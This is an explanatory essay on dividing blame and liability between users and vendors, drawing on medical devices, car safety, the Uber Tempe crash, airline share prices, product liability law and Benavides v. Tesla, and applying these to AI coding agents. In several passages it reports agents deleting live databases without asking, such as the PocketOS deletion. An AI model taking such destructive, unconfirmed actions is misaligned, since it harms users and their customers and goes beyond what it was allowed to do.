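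Testing rules matter more than new terminology, which a manufacturer can adopt without changing its devices. Since 1997, US regulations have required makers of most medical devices to check that a design meets users' needs, including by testing it under real or simulated conditions of use. FDA guidance from 2016 recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each main group of users perform the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. If a nurse sets the wrong dose during a test, the manufacturer can't simply report that she ignored the manual and has to find out why she made the mistake and consider changing the device.

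An equivalent test for a coding agent would give ordinary developers a realistic project containing a live database and an access token with broad permissions. The testers would record how often the agent and its user together destroyed data. This would be fairer than testing the agent alone, because it would also show whether people read the agent's confirmation messages.

Unsafe devices stayed on the market even with the new vocabulary and design rules. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. It concluded that many of the problems came from faulty design, including confusing screens. Baxter, a manufacturer, had failed for years to correct one of its pumps, and the change in terminology had not taken that pump off the market. In 2010 the FDA used its power to remove products and ordered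 Baxter to recall about 200,000 of the pumps.

### Cars: from the driver to the vehicle

For decades, the American car industry summarized road safety as "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement". *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that engineering meant designing roads, and education and enforcement meant improving drivers, so the slogan left out the cars.

Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the view that drivers were to blame for car injuries. One of its main subjects was the "second collision", in which the people in a crashing car hit its interior. A driver might cause the first collision, but the manufacturer's design affects whether the steering column then goes through his chest. Separating the two collisions let critics demand safer cars without claiming that drivers were careful.

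Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and the first federal standards for new cars took effect in 1968. Manufacturers had to fit seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. But several states had already passed seat belt laws in the early 1960s, and American manufacturers had made front lap belts standard in their 1964 models.

General Motors also changed the Corvair, the car Nader criticized most, before his book appeared. It improved the car's suspension for the 1964 model and redesigned it for 1965, while facing more than a hundred lawsuits over the earlier cars. A 1972 federal study found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars, so Nader's argument about the second collision has held up better than his most famous example.

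Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to 3.3 in 1980. But the rate had been falling for decades before the law, and lower speed limits after 1973 probably helped. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which canceled much of the benefit. Other researchers have disputed the size of this effect, but AI agents raise the same worry, that users may be careless if vendors bear every loss.

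Safety also still depended on drivers. In the early 1980s, only about one in seven American drivers wore the seat belts that manufacturers had installed. Use rose after states began fining people for not wearing them, starting with New York in 1984. Because this safeguard worked only if drivers used it, getting the full benefit took pressure on both manufacturers and drivers.

### The Tempe crash

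On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed, had been looking at her phone.

The NTSB's 2019 report found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The report attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

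In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

*Unsafe at any AUC* presents the driver as a moral crumple zone, because she took the blame when a larger system had failed. This is partly right, since Uber gave her a task that people do badly and removed the colleague who might have noticed that she was distracted. But she could have put the phone away, so she had more control than the label suggests. The paper's short account leaves out the phone and the NTSB's findings against Uber, though those findings would have strengthened its case. It also describes Herzberg as a bicyclist, although she was on foot.

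Uber suspended testing after the crash and returned to public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car and the factory braking switched on. Only the driver faced charges, and the indictment came almost two years after Uber made these changes. Uber had also settled with Herzberg's family, Arizona's governor had banned its tests, and the NTSB was investigating. Because Uber was under heavy pressure whatever happened to the driver, its changes do little to contradict the claim that blaming the operator protects the company.

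### How far the parallels reach

*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that the AI industry is repeating mistakes that other industries made before their disasters. One, which it calls "kick the can", is that designers leave hard decisions to operators and then blame them for the results. It traces the practice to early factories, whose owners and machine designers blamed injured workers. A safety text from 1915 proposed the better approach of designing machines so that work could not continue until the worker had taken any action essential to safety. A confirmation step for an agent follows the same principle, although it is easier to bypass than a well-designed mechanical gate.

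The paper's most useful parallel is with Uber, and some evidence from outside the disasters supports it. People are bad at watching automation that rarely fails, and a company that relies on users to catch an agent's mistakes has the same problem Uber had.

The paper's broader list of warning signs, which includes constant rushing, hostility to bad news and pressure to grow, is less convincing as an explanation. The paper illustrates each sign with a disaster such as Chernobyl or the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Many companies that never had a disaster probably rushed and disliked bad news too. Without a comparison group, the examples show that these conditions can precede an accident, but not how much they raise the risk.

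The paper also criticizes AI developers for focusing on the model instead of the whole system around it. The criticism is fair, since the PocketOS deletion required both a bad guess and a badly protected endpoint. But better components can prevent many accidents. In Wang and colleagues' replications, a newer model caused less harm than older ones under the same hazards. A vendor could misuse the systems argument to claim that safety depends on everything except its product, much as car makers once did.

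The paper's best example of success comes from software. Large technology companies use a practice called site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept. If a service exceeds this "error budget", engineers can delay new features. The companies accept the delay because outages cost them money and damage their reputations. The paper concludes that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment to safety has to come from outside, for instance through regulation. This closely matches the economic argument that a vendor neglects losses that fall on other people.

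### The case for blaming individuals

Some operators are reckless and deserve blame, and nothing in this history shows otherwise. When a pilot flies drunk, the fault is not in the cockpit's design. Similarly, a user who knows that an agent can delete customers' records, but switches off every confirmation step to save time, has made a choice that the vendor tried to prevent.

Blame also gives people a reason to take care. In the invented example from the economic argument, users who expect the vendor to cover every loss stop making backups. Professionals may be careful out of pride or concern for others, but relying on that alone would be risky.

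The most troubling objection to blaming the system is that it can leave nobody accountable. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that responsibility for accidents belongs to the system as a whole, but a system cannot resign or pay compensation. If a company's managers ignored a known danger, attributing the accident to many interacting factors protects them just as blaming "user error" does. The paper seems to allow for this, since it recommends sharing safety work widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision.

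Aviation and medicine have settled on a compromise called "just culture". The psychologist James Reason popularized the term in the 1990s, and the safety consultant David Marx developed a widely used version for hospitals. It classifies conduct by the choice a person made, regardless of the outcome.

| Conduct | Example with an agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Pasting the wrong database name | Support the person and repair the design |
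| Risky habit whose danger the person does not see | Approving every request without reading it | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the habit |
| Knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk | Giving an agent live customer data after a warning, with no backup | Discipline |

Reason also suggested a substitution test. If other people with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation, blaming the person who did it will achieve little. By that test, Crane's forgotten token looks like an honest mistake, because many developers have left one in a file. The way he kept his backups is closer to a risky habit, since he had access to documentation that described the danger.

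Under just culture, someone still has to decide which category a case belongs in, and that person usually knows the outcome. The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who had reported her own fatal error, shows how differently a court may draw the line. Just culture was also developed for employers judging their own staff. A vendor and its customer have no common employer, and each has a financial interest in calling the other reckless.

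The idea would be more useful for agents if people applied it to companies too. A vendor that fails to foresee a strange sequence of commands could have made an honest mistake. It would be much harder to excuse a vendor that knew from tests that its agent deletes data without asking, and released it without a confirmation step that was easy to add.

### What made the manufacturers act

These histories do not show that manufacturers improved their products because people stopped blaming operators, since other pressures changed at the same time. While Congress was writing the 1966 car safety law, General Motors was defending itself in court and publicly apologizing for having had Nader investigated. A federal appeals court held that year that the company had no duty to make cars safe in a collision, but another held in 1968 that it did.

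Blame and regulation probably influenced each other. Nader's argument gave Congress a reason to regulate cars, and the new standards gave people a reason to blame manufacturers whose cars did not meet them. Changing who got the blame may have been necessary for some of these reforms but not sufficient.

The lever mistake is the most informative comparison because the cause and the remedy stayed almost the same. The wartime air force owned the planes, employed the pilots and paid for the crashes, so it had a strong reason to modify the controls once Chapanis explained the problem. Beech sold its planes to other people, who presumably paid for most of the repairs themselves or through insurance, and it kept its layout until 1984. War and peace differ in many other ways, but the contrast fits the prediction that a company acts sooner when the losses are its own. It also suggests that a correct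 diagnosis can go unused for decades if those who could act on it bear little of the cost.

### Who would investigate an agent failure?

Aviation could correct its early judgments partly because it has independent investigators. The NTSB can demand evidence and inspect wreckage, and airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash. Because the NTSB is separate from the FAA, it can criticize the regulator as well as the manufacturer and the pilot. US law keeps the board's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, which lets it look for causes without deciding who pays. The board cannot order changes, so its 1980 letter could only recommend that the FAA make Beech move the switch.

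Agents have no real equivalent. AISI and METR have skilled investigators, but AISI was examining an incident in its own tests, and METR had access because Anthropic granted it. California requires large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but the law concerns catastrophic risks, so a deleted database would not normally qualify. The incident collections described earlier rely mainly on what users, reporters and companies choose to publish.

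The evidence about an agent failure is also scattered. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that software teams keep detailed histories of their code but often record the reasons for their decisions haphazardly. Anyone investigating the PocketOS deletion properly would have needed Crane's Cursor settings, the agent's session log, Railway's server records and Anthropic's test results. A different party held each of these, and the companies had reasons to keep some of them private.

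An investigator of AI agent failures could start by comparing accident records, which is much simpler than running a crash laboratory. The NTSB identified the Beech problem by going through four years of files on one type of accident and comparing each aircraft model's share of those accidents with its share of the fleet. Doing the same for deleted databases would require vendors to report the deletions and how often people use each agent. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether an agent with many known deletions is more prone to them or just more widely used.

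## Whether blame costs companies money: share prices, lawsuits and contracts

A company blamed for an accident may change nothing if the blame doesn't cost it money. Economists' most direct tests of whether blame costs companies money have been on airlines, because an airline's share price shows within hours how much investors expect a crash to cost.

### Share prices after air crashes

An event study compares a company's share price after an event with the price expected from movements in the wider market. If the shares fall by 2% on a day when a 0.5% fall was expected, investors have taken 1.5% off the company's value because of the event.

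In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) used this method to test whether it matters whose fault a crash was. They divided 56 fatal crashes between 1964 and 1987 into 34 caused by pilot error, which counted as the airline's fault, and 22 that were not the airline's fault. Rose (1991) reports their results in *Fear of Flying?*, a survey of research on airline safety.

After a crash caused by pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6% on the first day and 2.3% over two days, a loss of $22m to $31m in 1990 dollars. After the other crashes, the estimated falls were about half as large, but these estimates were very imprecise. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors do not penalize an airline for a crash it did not cause.

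Rose is more cautious, because a statistical test could not rule out that investors reacted the same way to both groups of crashes. The second group had only 22 crashes, so the study could easily have missed a real fall in share prices. The study is good evidence that crashes blamed on the airline cost it money, but it only suggests that the blame causes the loss.

Airlines usually insure their planes and their liability to passengers, so most of the fall in their share prices after a crash must reflect costs that investors expected later. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that the higher premiums insurers charged came to about $10m per crash, between a third and a half of the total fall.

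Lost customers might explain the rest. Rose describes a 1988 study by Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman, which found that crashes barely affected demand between 1960 and 1977, when the government regulated fares and routes. For 13 accidents after deregulation, it found that airlines lost traffic equal to 10% to 15% of a normal month's, mostly in the first two months. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it implies more than $100m in lost revenue per accident, far more than the fall in share values, so at least one of the two figures is probably misleading.

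More recent evidence on customers is no clearer. YouGov concluded from its brand surveys that a Delta crash in February 2025 had little short-term effect on ticket sales. But the surveys didn't track actual purchases. YouGov also averaged the answers over eight weeks and took its last reading 17 days after the crash, so most of the answers in that reading came from before the crash.

Executives may also ignore a fall in the share price if they expect it to be brief. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline shares after accidents but attributed them to short-term trading. They concluded that the falls do not directly motivate airlines to improve safety.

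### The company that made the plane

An airline operates aircraft that another company designed, so it is more like the user of an AI agent than the vendor. The aircraft manufacturer is more like the vendor, but the evidence on manufacturers is weaker.

*Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that a manufacturer lost $21.3m on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Chalk argued that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss, so market forces must also contribute.

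However, Rose points out that the average depends heavily on one of Chalk's 19 accidents, the May 1979 crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago, which killed 273 people. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days, then another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every DC-10. It regained some of the initial loss when maintenance emerged as the likely cause. Chalk's data show no significant effect for accidents involving Boeing or Lockheed aircraft.

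A second DC-10 crash, in 1989, also led to early reports of a design problem, but this time McDonnell Douglas's shares followed the market. About one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided the plane for two weeks. After eight weeks, bookings were within 10% of their earlier level. The government did not ground the fleet after this crash, so the 1979 fall in the share price may have been mainly a reaction to the regulator's decision to ground it.

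Investors can also act before anyone knows who was at fault. Boeing's shares fell by about 5% on the day an Air India Dreamliner crashed in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). American Airlines' shares held up after an army helicopter collided with one of its flights earlier that year, according to Salon (2025). These two cases fit the idea that investors guess who is at fault, but a manufacturer whose shares recover once investigators blame someone else has lost little money over a safety problem.

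### Investors and AI failures

No event study found so far isolates failures by AI agents, and those on other AI incidents are mostly small or indirect. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21% at five American firms. One firm can easily distort an average of five. If one had lost 60% for other reasons, it would account for 12 of those 21 percentage points. Across the financial industry, the loss over three days was only 0.13%.

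Data breaches are a useful comparison because they also involve damage to customers' data and arguments about who should have prevented it. Earlier research found that cyber incidents reduced share prices. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found that the effect across the market was no longer statistically significant after correcting for two common sources of false precision. One is that share prices fluctuate more than usual after an incident.

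Investors seem to care about AI risks in general. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) ranked American companies by an outside agency's environmental, social and governance ratings and followed their shares after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Over about two weeks, shares in the lowest-rated fifth returned 2.9 percentage points less than expected, while those in the highest-rated fifth returned about one point more. The difference was larger for companies more exposed to AI and was most closely related to how companies handled privacy and data security.

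Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology firms from their sample, so their evidence covers companies that adopt AI, not those that sell it. Investors apparently expected adopters to bear some of the cost when AI goes wrong. The event they studied was a product release, and nobody had yet blamed these companies for anything.

Companies' filings are indirect evidence of which failures they expect to pay for, because American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, a category that includes errors and security weaknesses. They did so for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation,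 for which no individual can easily sue.

A deleted database would count as a system failure, which suggests that vendors see such accidents as a possible expense, though apparently a remote one. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents to investors, and Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in advance in just 8 of 150 cases. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident is too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Amazon. Their study measures what companies disclosed, not what they paid, and it left out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was filing with the securities regulator.

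Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. A vendor might therefore reduce the financial cost of a failure by warning investors about the risk beforehand, without making the agent any safer.

According to Mondaq, 38% of S&P 500 companies list reputational damage as a risk of AI, more than list any other AI risk. Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI* quotes a think tank's warning that a single lapse can "quickly cascade into customer attrition". These are predictions, and companies also have a legal reason to mention even risks they think unlikely, since investors can sue them for concealing one.

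### Does liability make products safer?

Lawsuits can cost a company money even when its share price and sales do not fall. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that the threat of lawsuits makes widely sold products much safer, because buyers and regulators already watch those products. The studies they reviewed, of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, did not show that liability had reduced accidents. Polinsky and Shavell also estimate that for every dollar victims receive, about another dollar goes to legal and administrative costs.

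In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), the legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that this evidence is far too thin to justify removing liability. Failing to detect an effect in three industries does not show that none exists. They also objected to judging the law only by its effects on accidents and compensation, because a lawsuit lets an injured person hold a company to account. That second objection may be right, but it does not bear on whether liability makes products safer.

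Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for agents than for cars. It relies on regulators to set safety standards where buyers know too little, and no regulator requires a coding agent to ask before deleting a database. The argument about customers is also weaker for accidents that most users will never experience.

Some of the best evidence for their side comes from small aircraft. In 1994, the US Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which prevented most lawsuits against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old. Accidents then fell, which Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) attributes largely to changes in how much and how people flew. Owners retired older planes, and pilots made fewer night flights, filed more flight plans and wore their seat belts more often. Accidents without mechanical failure, the kind pilots could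 do most to prevent, fell notably.

The law moved costs to aircraft users and made them safer, which is a counterexample to the worry about blaming users. But a manufacturer can do little to improve an 18-year-old plane, so the law gave up few precautions by manufacturers. An agent vendor can change every customer's product in one update, so making only users responsible for agent failures would give up many more precautions.

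Research suggests that liability's effect on innovation depends on its size. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore studied American manufacturers in the 1980s. Low and moderate liability costs increased their research spending relative to sales, while very high costs reduced it. At the average level, liability raised research spending by about 15%. Research is not the same as safety, but the effect was stronger for new products, where lawsuits over bad designs should have the most influence, than for manufacturing methods.

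The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a case in which liability went too far. Around 1990, patients sued over failed jaw implants, and some of the suits named DuPont, which had supplied only the raw material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo estimate that patents for implants subsequently fell by 36% compared with patents for other medical devices. Model developers are in a similar position, because they sell a component to many toolmakers and may earn little from each. If they faced unlimited liability for every product built on their models, some might refuse to supply the makers of risky products.

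Another study by Galasso and Luo, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), comes closer to connecting bad publicity with safer products. In late 2009, the press reported that CT scanners in American hospitals had given patients far too much radiation. Manufacturers then patented more technology for reducing radiation and brought out more new products than makers of comparable devices. The Food and Drug Administration concluded that the scanners had probably not malfunctioned and that hospitals had used them improperly, but still asked manufacturers to add safeguards.

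In this case, blaming the user did not stop the vendors from improving their products. Galasso and Luo attribute the improvements to the news increasing demand for safer scanners. However, hospitals are expert buyers, and their patients could ask about radiation. The study also measures fear of a risk, which can be high even when people agree that the manufacturer did nothing wrong.

Legal pressure has preceded some changes to AI products too. In November 2021, Meta stopped using face recognition on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues note that a court had approved a $650m privacy settlement with the company eight months earlier. The settlement was large enough to be a plausible reason for the decision, though the timing does not prove that it was.

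### A jury divides the fault: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

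McGee, the driver, admitted that he was at fault. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* quotes a Tesla statement that accused the plaintiffs of "blaming the car when the driver – from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility." In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami still found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury assigned the other 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs.

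The jury valued their losses at about $129m. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed $19.5m to Benavides's estate and $23.1m to Angulo. The jury then added $200m in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

| What Tesla would pay | Amount | Share of the $129m loss |
|---|---|---|
| Its 33% of the fault | $42.6m | 33% |
| All the compensation, if Florida used joint and several liability | $129m | 100% |
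| Its 33% of the fault plus punitive damages (the verdict) | $242.6m | 188% |

The same finding of fault can therefore produce very different incentives. With compensation alone, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would have reason to spend up to 33 cents to prevent a dollar of harm. Punitive damages raise that to $1.88. Polinsky and Shavell have argued in other work that such a multiple makes sense if a company usually escapes paying. If a manufacturer pays for only one in five of the accidents it should pay for, it needs to pay five times its share each time to face the full cost. Juries rarely have the information to calculate the right multiple.

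The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked geofencing that would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. AI agents could have rough equivalents, such as limits that keep them out of live systems, checks that users read what they approve, and blocks on dangerous commands.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups, one of which represents insurers, argue that these features were not standard in 2019. They also say that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary hazards and cause a rear-end collision. In their view, if including some safety features exposes a company to punishment for leaving out others, it will be discouraged from including any.

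Some of this is persuasive, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's own controls, so it is uncertain how much the missing features would have helped. The claim about industry practice is weaker, because General Motors had been selling a system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways since 2017. Judging products only by common practice would also protect companies when the whole industry leaves out the same safeguard.

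In February 2026, District Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, so Tesla may never pay the full amount.

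The case shows that a vendor can be ordered to pay large damages even when a jury puts most of the blame on the user. It is weaker evidence that damages change products, because Tesla had already strengthened Autopilot's checks on driver attention 20 months before the verdict. It did so in a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, under pressure from the federal safety regulator.

### What customers agree to

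Benavides had never signed a contract with Tesla, and she suffered a physical injury. Someone who loses data to an agent usually has no physical injury and has accepted the vendor's terms, which leave most of the loss with the user.

Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms exclude compensation for lost data, revenue and goodwill, and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Its 2025 consumer terms make users responsible for actions its services take on their behalf, and warn that these actions may contain errors or differ from what the user intended. They limit the company's liability to six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users set the limit at 12 months of fees or $100.

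Suppose a small company pays $200 a month for an agent, which then destroys data worth $20,000. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to 12 months' fees, the company can recover at most $2,400, or 12% of the loss. In the cost-sharing example from the economic argument, the vendor would pay for a guardrail only if it had to bear at least 62.5% of the loss. The limit stays at $2,400 even if everyone who reads about the accident blames the vendor entirely. If the contract also excludes liability for lost data, the vendor may owe nothing.

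The limit matters less for large customers. A company that pays $1m a year has a cap far above a $20,000 loss, so the exclusion for lost data is the main barrier to recovering the money. Large companies can also negotiate better terms, while small ones usually accept the standard contract and are less likely to have the staff to catch an agent's mistakes.

A chain of contracts can further protect the model developer. Someone who uses Cursor buys it from Anysphere and may have no contract with Anthropic. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* leaves how toolmakers and model developers divide liability to contract law, because both are likely to be corporations able to negotiate. This is reasonable when the two are similar in size, but a new toolmaker has little power to make a large model developer accept responsibility for its model's behavior.

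The user's customers, such as the car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS, have not agreed to any of these limits. But under the economic loss rule, American courts often reject negligence claims from people who have lost only money and have no contract with the defendant. If such a claim succeeded, the user might still have to pay. OpenAI's terms require business customers to cover OpenAI's losses from other people's claims about their use of the service.

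Courts may refuse to enforce these clauses if the vendor was grossly negligent or deceived its customers, and consumer law in many countries restricts them. A vendor that advertised a guardrail it knew did not work would find it much harder to rely on such a clause than one whose agent made an unforeseen mistake. But proving that the vendor knew would require its internal records, and few people with a $20,000 loss would pay a lawyer to obtain them.

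### Three new laws

Legislators have begun to change how responsibility for AI is divided, but their laws do little for a business that loses data.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law therefore prevents legal responsibility from stopping at the agent, as blame often did in the experiments with mock jurors. However, a vendor can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else, such as the user, was at fault. AB 316 does not invalidate the liability limits in the vendor's contracts either.

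Colorado's rule is more direct but much narrower. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, that divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. It covers only claims under state antidiscrimination law over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced, so it would not apply if an agent deleted a database. If a company's software unlawfully screened out older job applicants, the software's developer could have to pay part of the damages.

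The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes furthest. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. The maker of a defective component, which could include a model developer, can also be liable. Contracts cannot exclude or limit this liability. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules.

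The directive also lets individuals, but not companies, claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, unless they used the data even partly for professional purposes. A parent whose agent deleted the family photographs might therefore recover the cost of restoring them. PocketOS could claim nothing under the directive for its reservations, and Professor Baude probably could not claim for his lecture notes.

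Under the European rules, a court can still reduce compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, but not merely because a third party also contributed. A vendor could therefore argue that the user should have kept a backup. These rules are closer to the economic argument's conditional rule than a habit of blaming users is, because the court must first ask whether the product was defective.

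Excluding business data makes sense if companies can protect themselves through contracts and insurance, which is more realistic for large companies than for a three-person firm. This exclusion leaves the accidents most typical of coding agents outside the strictest of the three laws.

### Customers and insurers

A contract limits what a vendor owes its existing customers, but they can still leave and others may not sign up. Each customer's annual fee may be small compared with that customer's loss, but the lost fees add up if many customers leave. If the invented vendor has 10,000 customers who each pay $2,400 a year, losing 3% of them costs it $720,000 in annual revenue. That is more than the $500,000 a year it spends on its guardrail, although the comparison leaves out what the vendor saves by serving fewer customers.

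Whether users leave depends on how easily they can switch and whether they believe a rival is safer. Public comparisons can help them judge which product is safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an independent audit that published the error rates of commercial AI systems for different groups of people, after which the providers narrowed the gaps. The audit gave buyers numbers to compare, unlike an argument about whether one user was careless. A similar test of how often agents delete data without asking could affect sales even among people who blame users for past accidents.

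Insurers might put pressure on vendors even if the public blames no one. In the invented example, a single user would almost never see a destructive action, but an insurer that covered all 10,000 users would see about 100 a year. It could work out which agents cause the most claims and charge the people who use them more.

Insurance discounts could make the guardrail pay for itself. If users already keep backups, the guardrail saves $80 per user per year and costs the vendor $50. An insurer could cut premiums by up to $80 for users whose agent has the guardrail, and those users could use the savings to pay the vendor an extra $50. The airlines in Mitchell and Maloney's study faced similar pressure when their premiums rose after crashes.

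Insurers might instead require only backups, which cost $10 per user and are easier to check. They might also refuse to cover agents. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An exclusion leaves the loss with the user, just as a vendor's contract does, and nobody then collects the claims that would show which agents are dangerous. Some large customers might still demand better terms from vendors, since they could no longer pass the risk to an insurer.
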